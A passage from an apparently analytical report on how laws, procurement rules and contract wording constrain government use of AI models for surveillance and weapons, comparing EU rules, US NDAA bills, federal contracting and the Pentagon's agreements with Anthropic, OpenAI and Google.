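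Four of the bans concern surveillance. Nobody may build or expand a facial recognition database by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or camera footage. Nobody may use AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Using biometric data to infer someone's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation is also banned, except when labelling lawfully acquired data. Police may not identify people remotely and in real time in publicly accessible places, except to search for particular victims or missing people, to respond to a specific and imminent threat to life or of a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, the country must have passed a law allowing the use, and the police need approval from a court or an independent authority. They must get it in advance or, if the matter is urgent,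 request it within 24 hours.

The EU AI Act's bans mostly concern faces, bodies and predictions about individuals. They don't cover transcribing a million phone calls or linking a phone subscription to a car registration, although data protection law still applies to both. The Act is therefore strictest about the kinds of surveillance that worried legislators before language models became common, and it covers less of the analysis those models do best.

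It also has a large exclusion. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to systems that someone sells or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation does so. A private contractor working for an army can therefore rely on the exclusion too. The Act's preamble explains what happens when a product crosses the line:

- A company sells a system for civilian use and an army then uses it for a military purpose. That military use falls outside the Act, with or without changes to the system.
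- An army has a system built for itself and later lends it to the police. The police use falls within the Act, even if it is temporary, and whoever puts the system to that use has to make sure it complies.
- A company sells one system for both markets. The system has to comply with the Act, but its military use remains outside.

The EU AI Act's military exclusion depends on the purpose a system is used for, which the agency using it knows. If a European army took an office assistant that met every requirement for civilian sale and used it to pick out couriers for an air strike, the Act would not apply. If the same unit passed its list to border police who used the tool to find people within the country, the Act could apply again.

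A government might call ordinary policing "national security". In a case on phone and internet records, the EU's Court of Justice held that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. That gives courts some basis for questioning the label, but only when a case comes before them. Companies that breach Article 5 risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each member state decides whether its own public bodies can be fined.

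The Act can reach American suppliers that sell in Europe. GSA's March draft would have required contractors to disclose whether they had configured a system to comply with a regulatory framework other than the US federal government's. Federal buyers would then at least have known whether a product had been configured to comply with European rules.

### A council vote before the purchase

Some American cities and counties limit purchases more directly, by requiring elected officials to approve surveillance technology before a department acquires it. Santa Clara County in California passed such an ordinance in 2016, and Seattle, Oakland and San Francisco have similar laws. The police department typically must describe the technology, explain its likely effects, and propose a policy for its use. Residents can comment before the vote, and the department reports every year.

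Unlike a developer's usage policy, this mechanism gives the public notice of a tool before the agency has it and leaves the decision to people whom residents can vote out. No other mechanism discussed here provides that advance notice.

The evidence on compliance is mixed at best. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance also banned city departments from using facial recognition, and Austin restricted it in 2020. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that police in both cities had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. San Francisco's police had done so at least five times and got no matches, while Austin's had received results from at least 13 searches. These are small numbers for big cities, so the restrictions probably reduced use of the technology a great deal. But they include only the searches that journalists could find, and officers needed only a willing colleague in a neighbouring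 force to get around the restrictions.

Rules triggered by a purchase work poorly for general-purpose AI models. A city buying a camera network knows it is buying surveillance, but an officer could take an office assistant bought for writing minutes and use it a year later to sort through seized messages. The model ordinance promoted by the American Civil Liberties Union addresses part of this problem by also requiring a vote before a department puts existing technology to a new surveillance use. That works if the department recognises and reports the new use. A city could make such uses easier to detect by keeping the logs of its AI tools and letting an auditor outside the police read them.

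### What Congress has passed and what it might add

Congress sets most of its rules for military AI in the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual law on defence policy. Under the fiscal 2026 act, which is in force, the Pentagon must tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days when it waives its directive on autonomous weapons, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The notice must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, and must give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Earlier acts require a briefing on any change to the directive and, until the end of 2029, an annual report on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons. These reporting duties don't prevent the Pentagon from waiving or changing the directive.

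The 2026 act also requires a common framework, due in June 2027, for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses. The Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems, and by then many of the models it uses today will be obsolete. The act counts a system as major only if it has at least 500 users a year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems might have few users. A targeting tool for a small planning staff could well be one.

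Both chambers go further in their fiscal 2027 bills, which the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) lists as H.R. 8800 in the House and S. 4784 in the Senate.

The House approach focuses on decisions made before a weapon is fired. Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026) reported in May that the House draft included an instruction for the Pentagon to update its policies on autonomous weapons and AI. The committee's version would extend the autonomous weapons directive to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". It would be one because rules on autonomous weapons normally exclude models that only propose targets.

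The Senate committee's bill has more detail about the weapons themselves. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would write into law the Pentagon's existing review process and its requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has never been clearly defined. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. The bill would also forbid AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not forbid AI to help choose nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

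Keeping records of targeting logic could be the most useful of these requirements, since an investigator could examine them after a strike went wrong. The records would be harder to produce for a language model than for a conventional program, because a model's explanation of an answer may not match how it reached that answer. Testing would fall to a Pentagon office whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

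The Senate committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the same bill calls for AI agents "at scale and speed", so the text is not an attempt to hold the military back. The Republican majority accepted language that largely came from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which suggests that basic rules on human judgment are not very controversial. A standalone Senate bill, S. 4682 (U.S. Congress), would similarly require human judgment for any autonomous weapon or AI capability that the Pentagon develops, acquires or operates. Such a rule would apply equally to models from Anthropic, xAI and the Pentagon itself.

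The bills do less to limit domestic surveillance. The Arms Control Association found the Senate committee's protections less specific than those in rival Democratic proposals. In the House, an amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June lists domestic monitoring, profiling and predictive analytics among the risks of advanced AI, where these touch on the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. But the amendment was only a proposal, and listing these practices as risks does not prohibit them.

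The two bills address vendors' terms, but mainly those on intellectual property. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds that both would make "government purpose rights" the default in contracts. These rights let the government use a supplier's technical data for its own purposes and share it with other contractors for government work. They would help the Pentagon have someone other than the supplier repair a system, but they do not settle whether a developer may refuse to let its model choose targets. Hegseth's order would still govern that question unless Congress addressed it separately.

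Neither bill had become law by early December 2026, for reasons that have little to do with AI. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 in favour of taking up its version, short of the 60 votes it needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Democrats were protesting against the war in Iran. The House passed its bill eight days later by 216 votes to 212. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) notes that the House had also arranged to attach a disputed law on voter identification.

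The defence bill's prospects had improved by 3 December. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that Senate Majority Leader John Thune said the bill had "come together" and needed to be attached to another bill. Thune took a procedural step toward combining it with a stopgap spending measure before government funding ran out on 11 December. Negotiators had not yet released a text, so it was unclear whether the bill would include the House's rule on target selection or the Senate's rule on targeting records.

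## Which contract governs the use, and whose terms prevail?

Unless Congress legislates on vendors' usage terms, the contract largely determines whether a developer's ban applies to an American agency. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, says in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* that contractors routinely tell the government how it may use their products, though much of the commentary on the 2026 dispute treated this as new. Whether a contractor can do so in a particular case depends on how the agency bought the product, the type of contract, and what the two sides negotiated.

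### How an agency gets a model

Agencies most often buy AI as ordinary commercial software, under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for contracts. The developer or a reseller signs with the agency. Under Part 12, as rewritten in the government's *FAR Overhaul*, officials are to accept the licence that the public gets, provided it is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs. The supplier doesn't have to grant wider rights unless it agrees to. So if the standard licence includes the usage policy, the policy binds the agency too, and the agency has to ask, and often pay, for any exception.

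Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language put into every Pentagon AI contract, but under Part 12 the Pentagon can't impose that language on a supplier that objects. It can still refuse to buy, and that threat may be enough to make the supplier agree.

Some agencies acquire a model without separately deciding to buy one. Microsoft's Copilot or Google's Gemini arrives as an upgrade to office software the agency already uses, under the terms of the existing subscription. An agency that wanted different terms for the AI would have to renegotiate the whole subscription, so the supplier's usual terms tend to stay in place.

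Part 12 also tells agencies to look first at existing government-wide contracts. The best known is GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, in effect a catalogue of products whose terms GSA has already negotiated. GSA signs the master contract with the developer or a reseller, and other agencies place orders under it. Those agencies are bound by the terms GSA accepted, including any usage policy, and have little authority to change them.

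Federal law overrides parts of a commercial licence. GSA's *552.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2023), the clause GSA uses for commercial purchases, deletes terms that would put the government under state law or send disputes to a forum the supplier chooses. It also voids any promise to cover the supplier's losses if that promise would break federal spending law. After the award, the supplier can't make material changes to its terms without the government's signature. An ordinary customer who accepts a usage policy "as it may be updated" has less protection. If a developer tightened its surveillance rule halfway through a schedule contract, the old rule would still apply to the agency until the government agreed to the new one.

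A ban on surveillance conflicts with none of these provisions, so it survives, but the supplier loses the usual means of enforcing it. Under the same clause, a supplier that believes an agency has broken the licence may not suspend or revoke access unless the contract allows it. The supplier also can't get a court order to stop the agency unless a statute explicitly provides for one.

An agency with unusual needs can instead negotiate a contract under Part 15 of the regulation, bargaining with the developer or a main contractor over usage rights, data and oversight. The developer's usage policy binds the agency only as far as the final contract includes it. If the developer attaches its commercial licence to a GSA contract of this kind, GSA's *552.232-78 Commercial Supplier Agreements* (2018) deletes much the same terms as it would in a commercial purchase. Part 15 gives a cautious agency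 the best chance to write its own restrictions, but the process is slow, and Tillipman finds that agencies often avoid it for AI.

The Pentagon increasingly uses other transaction agreements, which lie outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, for research, prototypes and the production that follows a successful prototype. In March 2025 the defense secretary made them a default for buying software through the Pentagon's software acquisition process, according to MITRE's *DoW Other Transactions*. The developer can sign directly with the Pentagon. Its usage policy binds the military only if the parties write it into the agreement, and the military has no automatic right to every lawful use. A successful prototype can lead to a production deal without a new competition, according to the Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023). Terms that a company accepted for an experiment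 may therefore end up governing a system in daily use.

In the last of these arrangements, the agency signs only with an integrator, and the developer's rights are in a separate commercial agreement with that integrator. Anthropic had both a direct prototype agreement with the Pentagon and an indirect route through Palantir's Maven Smart System. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, points out that in such cases the developer's direct agreement may not determine how people in the field use the model.

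"Flow-down" is when a main contractor passes the government's terms on to its subcontractors. The Pentagon's guide advises officials to consider which terms should flow down, and gives audits and security as examples. A subcontractor's usage policy, however, has to be passed up to the agency, and the main contractor may have little reason to press an important customer to accept it.

### What a developer can do about a breach

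Suppose a developer learns that an agency has used its model for something the contract forbids. Under a standard federal contract, the developer starts by submitting a written claim to the contracting officer, who manages the contract for the agency and decides the claim. If the developer disagrees with the decision, it can appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within a year. The Contract Disputes Act sets out this process.

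Meanwhile the developer has to keep the service running. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2023) requires the contractor to "proceed diligently with performance" until the dispute ends. If the contract documents conflict, the clause ranks a software licence above the agency's specification but below the paragraph on disputes. So the duty to keep performing prevails over a licence term that lets the developer close an account as soon as it finds a violation.

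The government is rewriting these rules. *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026) describes two sets of proposed regulations, published in June and September, with another to come. Pentagon contracting officers have used a revised disputes chapter since February 2026 under the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation*. The details may therefore change, but the rewrite can't repeal the Act, because it is a statute.

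A developer that wins a claim against the agency usually gets money, months or years later. The amount is also hard to work out. The agency paid for the service it received, so a forbidden search may have caused the developer no loss that a judge could calculate. The people the agency searched for suffered the harm, but they aren't parties to the contract.

The prohibition still has some legal value. A developer generally can't sue over a violation of other people's constitutional rights, but Tillipman notes that it can allege a breach of its own contract. Even a contract that only repeats existing law could therefore give the developer a claim it would otherwise lack.

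The government can end the contract much more quickly. The standard commercial clause lets it do so "for its sole convenience", without alleging that the supplier did anything wrong. It pays for the work done so far and the reasonable costs of stopping. The supplier has no matching right, so if it dislikes a use, it has to keep working and file a claim. An agency that dislikes a restriction can replace the supplier cheaply, and this imbalance affects negotiations before anyone breaks a rule.

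The Contract Disputes Act doesn't cover other transaction agreements. The Pentagon's guide states that there is "no statutory process" for disagreements about them, and suggests that officials write a process into the agreement. A developer could in principle get a better remedy than under a standard contract, such as a right to suspend the service on the day it finds a breach, but it could also end up with no useful remedy. The guide's examples of why a supplier might want a right to terminate are commercial, such as a technology proving less valuable than expected, and don't include misuse by the government. The guide also tells officials to consider whether the government should be able to change terms on its own authority. If the developer agreed to a broad enough power, the government could change a use restriction this way.

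A developer whose agreement has no dispute procedure might still have a case in court. Castellano (2019), in *Other Transactions Are Government Contracts*, argues that these agreements are contracts with the government and considers the consequences under the Tucker Act, which lets companies sue the United States for money over its contracts. If Castellano is right, the developer could seek damages, though again only after the event. Perkins Coie (2019), a law firm, lists fiscal law, the False Claims Act and criminal law among the rules that still apply to other transactions. The False Claims Act penalizes companies that cheat the government, so it does little for a company that the government has wronged.

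A developer with a right to terminate would still have trouble using it well, because by the time the developer acts, the agency already has the model's answers. If the intelligence analyst in the earlier example has already produced a list of twenty suspected couriers, the list is in another database, and withdrawing the model doesn't delete it or cancel an air strike based on it. A contract could require the agency to delete whatever it obtained through a forbidden use, but the developer would need some way to check. Termination also stops the permitted work, so it is a severe response to one office's misconduct.

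The government might also keep using a model after the developer terminates the contract. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that military commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic ordered them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep the technology until it had a replacement. Nobody has tested that threat against a termination clause, but a developer deciding whether to rely on such a clause would still have to take it seriously.

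### The same ban sold in three ways

In a hypothetical case, a federal agency acquires an AI model to sort complaints from the public. The model's usage policy forbids customers from monitoring people inside the United States. Eight months later, one of the agency's offices uploads 60,000 licence-plate readings and asks the model which cars were near three protests and who owns them.

| | Bought directly as a commercial product | Ordered through the GSA schedule | Built into an integrator's platform |
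|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Developer and agency | GSA and the developer or a reseller; the agency places an order | Integrator and agency |
| Does the ban bind the agency? | Yes, if the licence is part of the contract | Yes, if GSA accepted it in the master contract | Only if the integrator passed it on |
| Can the developer tighten the ban later? | Only with the agency's written agreement | Only with the government's signature | Only if the integrator's contract with the agency changes too |
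| What can the developer do about the breach? | Keep serving the agency and file a claim | The same, through the reseller if there is one | Act against the integrator |

The developer is in the strongest position when it sells directly, because it knows who the customer is and can file a claim itself. If it sells through a reseller on the schedule, the reseller holds the contract. A company without its own government contract generally can't file a claim under the Contract Disputes Act, so the developer would have to persuade the reseller to file one. The reseller might be reluctant, because it may sell hundreds of other products to the same agency.

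The schedule makes it easier for outsiders to learn the terms, because GSA's clause bars the supplier from treating the licence agreement itself as confidential. A journalist who suspected the agency of tracking protesters would therefore have a fair chance of learning whether the ban applied, though not whether the agency had broken it.

When an agency buys through an integrator, the result depends on the integrator's contract with the developer, which the agency may never have seen. If the integrator promised the developer to pass on the ban and then left it out of the agency's contract, the integrator is in breach and the agency is not. Ordinary commercial law governs that dispute, so the developer may be able to cut off the integrator faster than it could cut off a government customer. But this would punish the wrong party and could take the model away from every other agency on the platform.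 The integrator might still owe the agency a working product.

GSA's draft AI clause of March 2026 would have changed the result for the schedule. It would have overridden even terms of sale the government had already accepted, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). The licence-plate search would then have breached the contract only if it was unlawful. Under the narrower June version, the developer could argue instead that searching for protesters falls outside a contract for sorting complaints.

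If the agency had signed an other transaction agreement, nobody could fill in a column for it without reading the agreement.

### The Pentagon's prototype agreements of July 2025

The Pentagon used other transaction agreements for its four best-known purchases of generative AI. On 14 July 2025 its Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement to build prototypes. Each award was capped at $200 million, but HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, a public record of Anthropic's agreement, gives a value of only $1,999,998. The Pentagon didn't specify at the time which missions the work would support, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025).

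The public first saw the contract documents more than a year later, after The Intercept, a news site, sued under the Freedom of Information Act with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. It obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" across the armed forces, with applications ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting" and automated decisions. A purpose this broad hardly restricts anything, so any real limit has to come from other terms.

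All four agreements provide for data to pass both ways between the company and the Pentagon. An amendment to OpenAI's agreement, dated 27 February 2026, also places company engineers with the military to help staff set up and use the system, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in warfare, told Biddle that the extent of this collaboration casts doubt on the limits the companies say they have placed on the military. The collaboration does make the companies look less like distant vendors, but it doesn't prove that the limits are missing. An engineer who works beside the users is better placed to notice a forbidden use than anyone at company headquarters, though this helps only if the contract lets the engineer report it.

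The same amendment has a section titled "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. It might give OpenAI a right to inspect how the military uses its models, or it might only describe the Pentagon's own checks. The released documents for Google and xAI have no such section, but this may mean little because OpenAI's amendment covers the Pentagon's classified networks, and in September 2026 The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent documents.

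One unredacted passage led to a dispute about whether it was in the final contract. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a version of the contract labelled P00003 called for "OpenAI Mission Models", designed for national security with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a version with the same label. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of the pages it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the passage was in the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days afterwards, the lawyer said that the document was not the final version.

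OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the language, that the company rejected it and that the signed agreement doesn't include it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase isn't in any active contract with OpenAI. Both may well be right, since negotiators exchange drafts and records offices make mistakes, but neither gave The Intercept the final text. The February amendment has a section with the same heading on testing and refining "Mission Models", and the government blacked out everything beneath it. The safest conclusion is that the Pentagon wanted a model that seldom refuses, but outsiders can't tell whether it got one.

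When checking OpenAI's statement that its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, they also have only the extracts the company chose to publish. They have even less for the other three companies. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced further agreements with eight companies: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), Oracle, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Reflection. Two months later Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained in a letter to the Pentagon that it had provided "virtually no details" about the contracts.

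Congress can also examine such agreements through its audit office. According to the Pentagon's guide, a prototype agreement that provides for more than $5 million in payments must give the Comptroller General, who heads that office, access to records. Auditors could use those records to find out what a company promised and what it delivered. They would learn less about what soldiers typed into the model, unless the company had recorded that too.

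### Project Nimbus

Under Israel's Project Nimbus contract, the government's terms reportedly prevail over the vendors' terms of service. Google and Amazon supply cloud computing, including AI tools, to Israeli government bodies under the 2021 deal, which is worth about $1.2 billion. In October 2025 The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported on leaked Israeli documents about the contract's terms. According to their account, the companies may not restrict how government bodies, including the security services and the military, use the products. They also may not suspend or withdraw access, even if a customer violates their terms of service, and they face financial penalties if they do.

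Google has long said that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Nimbus, and that the contract isn't aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work related to weapons or intelligence. The policy could formally apply even if Google had promised never to cut off the customer. The newspapers also reported a secret signal that the companies would use to tell Israel when a foreign court had ordered them to hand over its data. Google and Amazon denied evading any legal obligations, which addresses the allegation about the signal more directly than the one about use restrictions.

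GSA's standard commercial clause contains a milder version of the second Nimbus term, because it bars a supplier from suspending an agency's access over an alleged breach. The supplier can still prohibit a use and bring a claim if an agency ignores the prohibition. Under Nimbus, if the reporting is accurate, Google and Amazon gave up the power to restrict uses as well as the power to suspend access.

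## How are the limits worded, and what do they still allow?

Unlike the reported Nimbus contract, the Pentagon's terms with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each included some wording about surveillance and autonomous weapons. The wording differs enough that an agency could breach one company's terms by doing something another company's terms permit.

### The three texts

Anthropic's limits are the shortest. The military version of its usage policy prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", as quoted by the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) explained both limits on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both the choice of targets and the attack.

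Amodei gives different reasons for the two limits. He considers mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, however well the model works. He says fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but he thinks today's models are too unreliable to run them. He says the Pentagon did not accept Anthropic's offer to work with it on reliability. Anthropic could therefore drop the weapons limit without abandoning a principle if it judged that the models and the oversight had become good enough.

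OpenAI published extracts from its agreement with the Pentagon on 28 February. The Pentagon may use the models for "all lawful purposes", but the models may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. They also may not make other high-stakes decisions that require a person's approval under the same rules. Intelligence work involving private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment and with several intelligence laws, orders and directives. The agreement also rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of U.S. persons' private information, "as consistent with these authorities".

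Critics found this wording too vague, as The Intercept (2026) reported, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Emil Michael at the Pentagon to rework it. On 2 March OpenAI announced two additions. One, which opens "consistent with applicable laws", bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the models for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals. The other records the Pentagon's understanding that this limit prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of these people, including by using personal information bought commercially.

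OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. That promise is not in the two sentences the company published. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that the two sides had not yet signed the new language.

Google has not published the terms of the classified agreement it reached in April. The Information, a technology news site, reported them, citing one person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters. In *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), Axios separately confirmed with a source that the deal allows "all lawful use".

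PYMNTS quotes Google's limits most fully. They cover mass surveillance inside the country and autonomous weapons, and the weapons limit expressly includes "target selection". The parties agree that Google's system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" these purposes. The sentence ends with the qualification "without appropriate human oversight and control". The Decoder quotes another sentence, under which the agreement gives no "right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".

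| | Anthropic | OpenAI, as amended in March | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and other listed work | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals | "Should not" serve domestic mass surveillance |
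| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where existing rules require human control | "Should not" serve autonomous weapons or target selection without appropriate human oversight |
| Who interprets the limit during use | Anthropic claims a say | The Pentagon | The Pentagon |
| Public evidence | Court order and Amodei's statement | Extracts chosen by OpenAI | Press reports |

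Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar "any lawful" terms. In July, Senator Warren (2026) asked seven of the companies for their signed agreements, which neither they nor the Pentagon had made public.

### Who decides what the words mean

Anthropic's prohibitions apply whether or not the law allows a use, and if the Pentagon disagrees about what counts as mass surveillance, Anthropic can argue for its own reading. OpenAI's February terms mostly refer to existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government interprets day to day. Tillipman regards this as the main difference between the two approaches. A judge might eventually decide a dispute over either text, but probably long after the disputed use.

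OpenAI's contract, for example, bars use of the model for domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". That Act generally keeps the military out of civilian policing, but other laws make exceptions. If the president relied on one of them to send troops into a city, the contract would allow more policing uses without anyone amending it. OpenAI could argue that the exception didn't apply, but the troops would already be using the model by then.

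The Pentagon objected on practical grounds to letting the supplier interpret the limits. In a court declaration, Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He called this an "approval role" in operations. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

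If Michael's account of the meeting is accurate, the Pentagon's worry was reasonable, because a commander can't wait for a company to answer the phone. But the worry was about the procedure for exceptions, and the two sides could have addressed it by defining the prohibited uses precisely and agreeing on exceptions in advance.

OpenAI defends its agreement by arguing that the contract language is only one of several protections. It hosts the models itself and controls the technical safeguards, and its security-cleared staff work with the users. It believes these measures make its limits more enforceable than those in Anthropic's original contract. It also says it asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms, hoping to calm the dispute.

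OpenAI reports that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it, so the company made sure the contract excluded it from lawful use. *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) describes an exchange, released in court in June, in which Amodei objected to "all lawful uses" because, in his view, US law does allow domestic surveillance. He also told Michael that wording the Pentagon had proposed appeared to "completely remove our redlines".

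Both descriptions of the law can be accurate if the Pentagon means something narrower by "surveillance" than Amodei does. An agency might call buying location records data acquisition, while the people in the records would probably call it surveillance. A contract that relies on existing law does not resolve this disagreement.

Tillipman accepts that OpenAI's technical controls may be the most meaningful protection in the deal, but she criticizes the contract for shifting interpretation to the Pentagon. The two sides may agree today on what the Fourth Amendment requires, but only until the government changes its interpretation. She quotes Altman telling employees in March that "You do not get to make operational decisions." This suggests that the company would be reluctant to challenge the Pentagon's interpretation during an operation. OpenAI could still consistently insist on a fixed prohibition,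 because ruling out a use in advance is different from second-guessing a mission.

### The decisive words

OpenAI's March amendment opens with the phrase "consistent with applicable laws", which lawyers could read in two ways. It might mean only that the ban is compatible with those laws, or it might limit the ban to surveillance that they already forbid. Tillipman thinks the rest of the published agreement supports the second, narrower reading.

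OpenAI could reasonably reply that the ban does more than repeat existing law, because the amendment expressly covers commercially acquired information, which agencies can often obtain legally. Courts usually prefer a reading that gives every part of a contract some effect, and this part would have very little if the ban only repeated existing law. The February text has no sentence covering such information, so Tillipman's criticism applies to it with more force.

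The word "intentionally" creates another gap. Suppose the Pentagon uses a model to map the contacts of a foreign arms dealer, and the map includes 400 Americans who once phoned the same shipping company. The Pentagon could say that it never intended to watch the Americans, even though it now has a file on each of them. Tillipman notes that compliance may then depend on how the agency describes the task rather than on what the task produces. She proposes defining domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results, or requiring special handling for them. The word "deliberate" in the amendment's other sentence creates the same gap.

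"Domestic" could refer to where the person is, where the data is or where the agency operates. The phrase "domestic surveillance" might not cover surveillance of an American student in Paris, but Anthropic's phrase "mass surveillance of Americans" might. Amodei's statement doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because he calls the same limit "mass domestic surveillance".

In American intelligence law, "U.S. persons" covers citizens, lawful permanent residents, and some companies and associations. It does not cover tourists, most foreign students or people living in the country without legal status. OpenAI's amendment adds "nationals", which extends it to a small group, mainly from American Samoa, who are US nationals but not citizens. Millions of people living in the United States are neither U.S. persons nor nationals. It is unclear whether Anthropic's term "Americans" includes them. Google's wording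 does not limit whose surveillance it covers.

The word "mass" appears in Anthropic's and Google's terms, but not in OpenAI's amendment. On its face, OpenAI's clause therefore protects a single journalist the Pentagon chooses to follow, while Anthropic's does not. None of the disclosed terms sets a number at which surveillance becomes mass surveillance. An agency could run 200 searches of 500 people each and argue that none was a mass search. A careful drafter would base the limit on the number of people covered by a whole project, perhaps over a year.

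A ban on "fully autonomous" weapons does not cover most of the ways the military uses AI to choose targets. Under Amodei's definition, a weapon is fully autonomous only if it removes humans entirely, so one person's approval is enough to take it outside the ban. He also called partially autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy". In the emails, Amodei apparently also tried to distinguish defensive from offensive uses. According to Dellinger, Michael replied that the Pentagon makes no such distinction between weapons.

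OpenAI's clause is narrower still, because it applies only where law or policy "requires human control". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve each target, so the clause may rarely have any effect. Warren quotes Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which concluded that nothing in the weapons language "does anything at all to constrain" the Pentagon's use of OpenAI's products. The agreement does require testing, but only by citing a directive the Pentagon must already follow.

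OpenAI's public summary describes stricter limits than the contract does. It lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" without the contract's qualification about existing rules. It also overstates the third limit, on high-stakes automated decisions, because the contract forbids automating such decisions only where law or policy already requires a human's approval.

The Pentagon can revise its own directive, so the contract's limits also depend on which version of the rules applies. OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", and that later changes therefore wouldn't loosen its limits. In the published extracts, only the weapons directive has a version date, 25 January 2023, which appears in the sentence about testing. The sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. Another clause may tie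 the contract to the current version of all the rules, but as Tillipman observes, the public can't assess how that would work without the full agreement.

A freeze would help if the rules became looser. It wouldn't add protections missing when the parties signed, and it might not stop government lawyers from reinterpreting an old statute.

The word "should" may make the limits in Google's agreement unenforceable. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told The Information that the phrase "is not intended for, and should not be used for" has no legal weight, according to The Decoder. If he is right, the Pentagon could use Gemini for mass surveillance without breaching the contract, though Google would have stated its disapproval. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", Axios reports. Of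 the three texts, only Google's mentions target selection, which gives it the broadest limits on weapons, though they are probably also the least binding.

### What the government can buy

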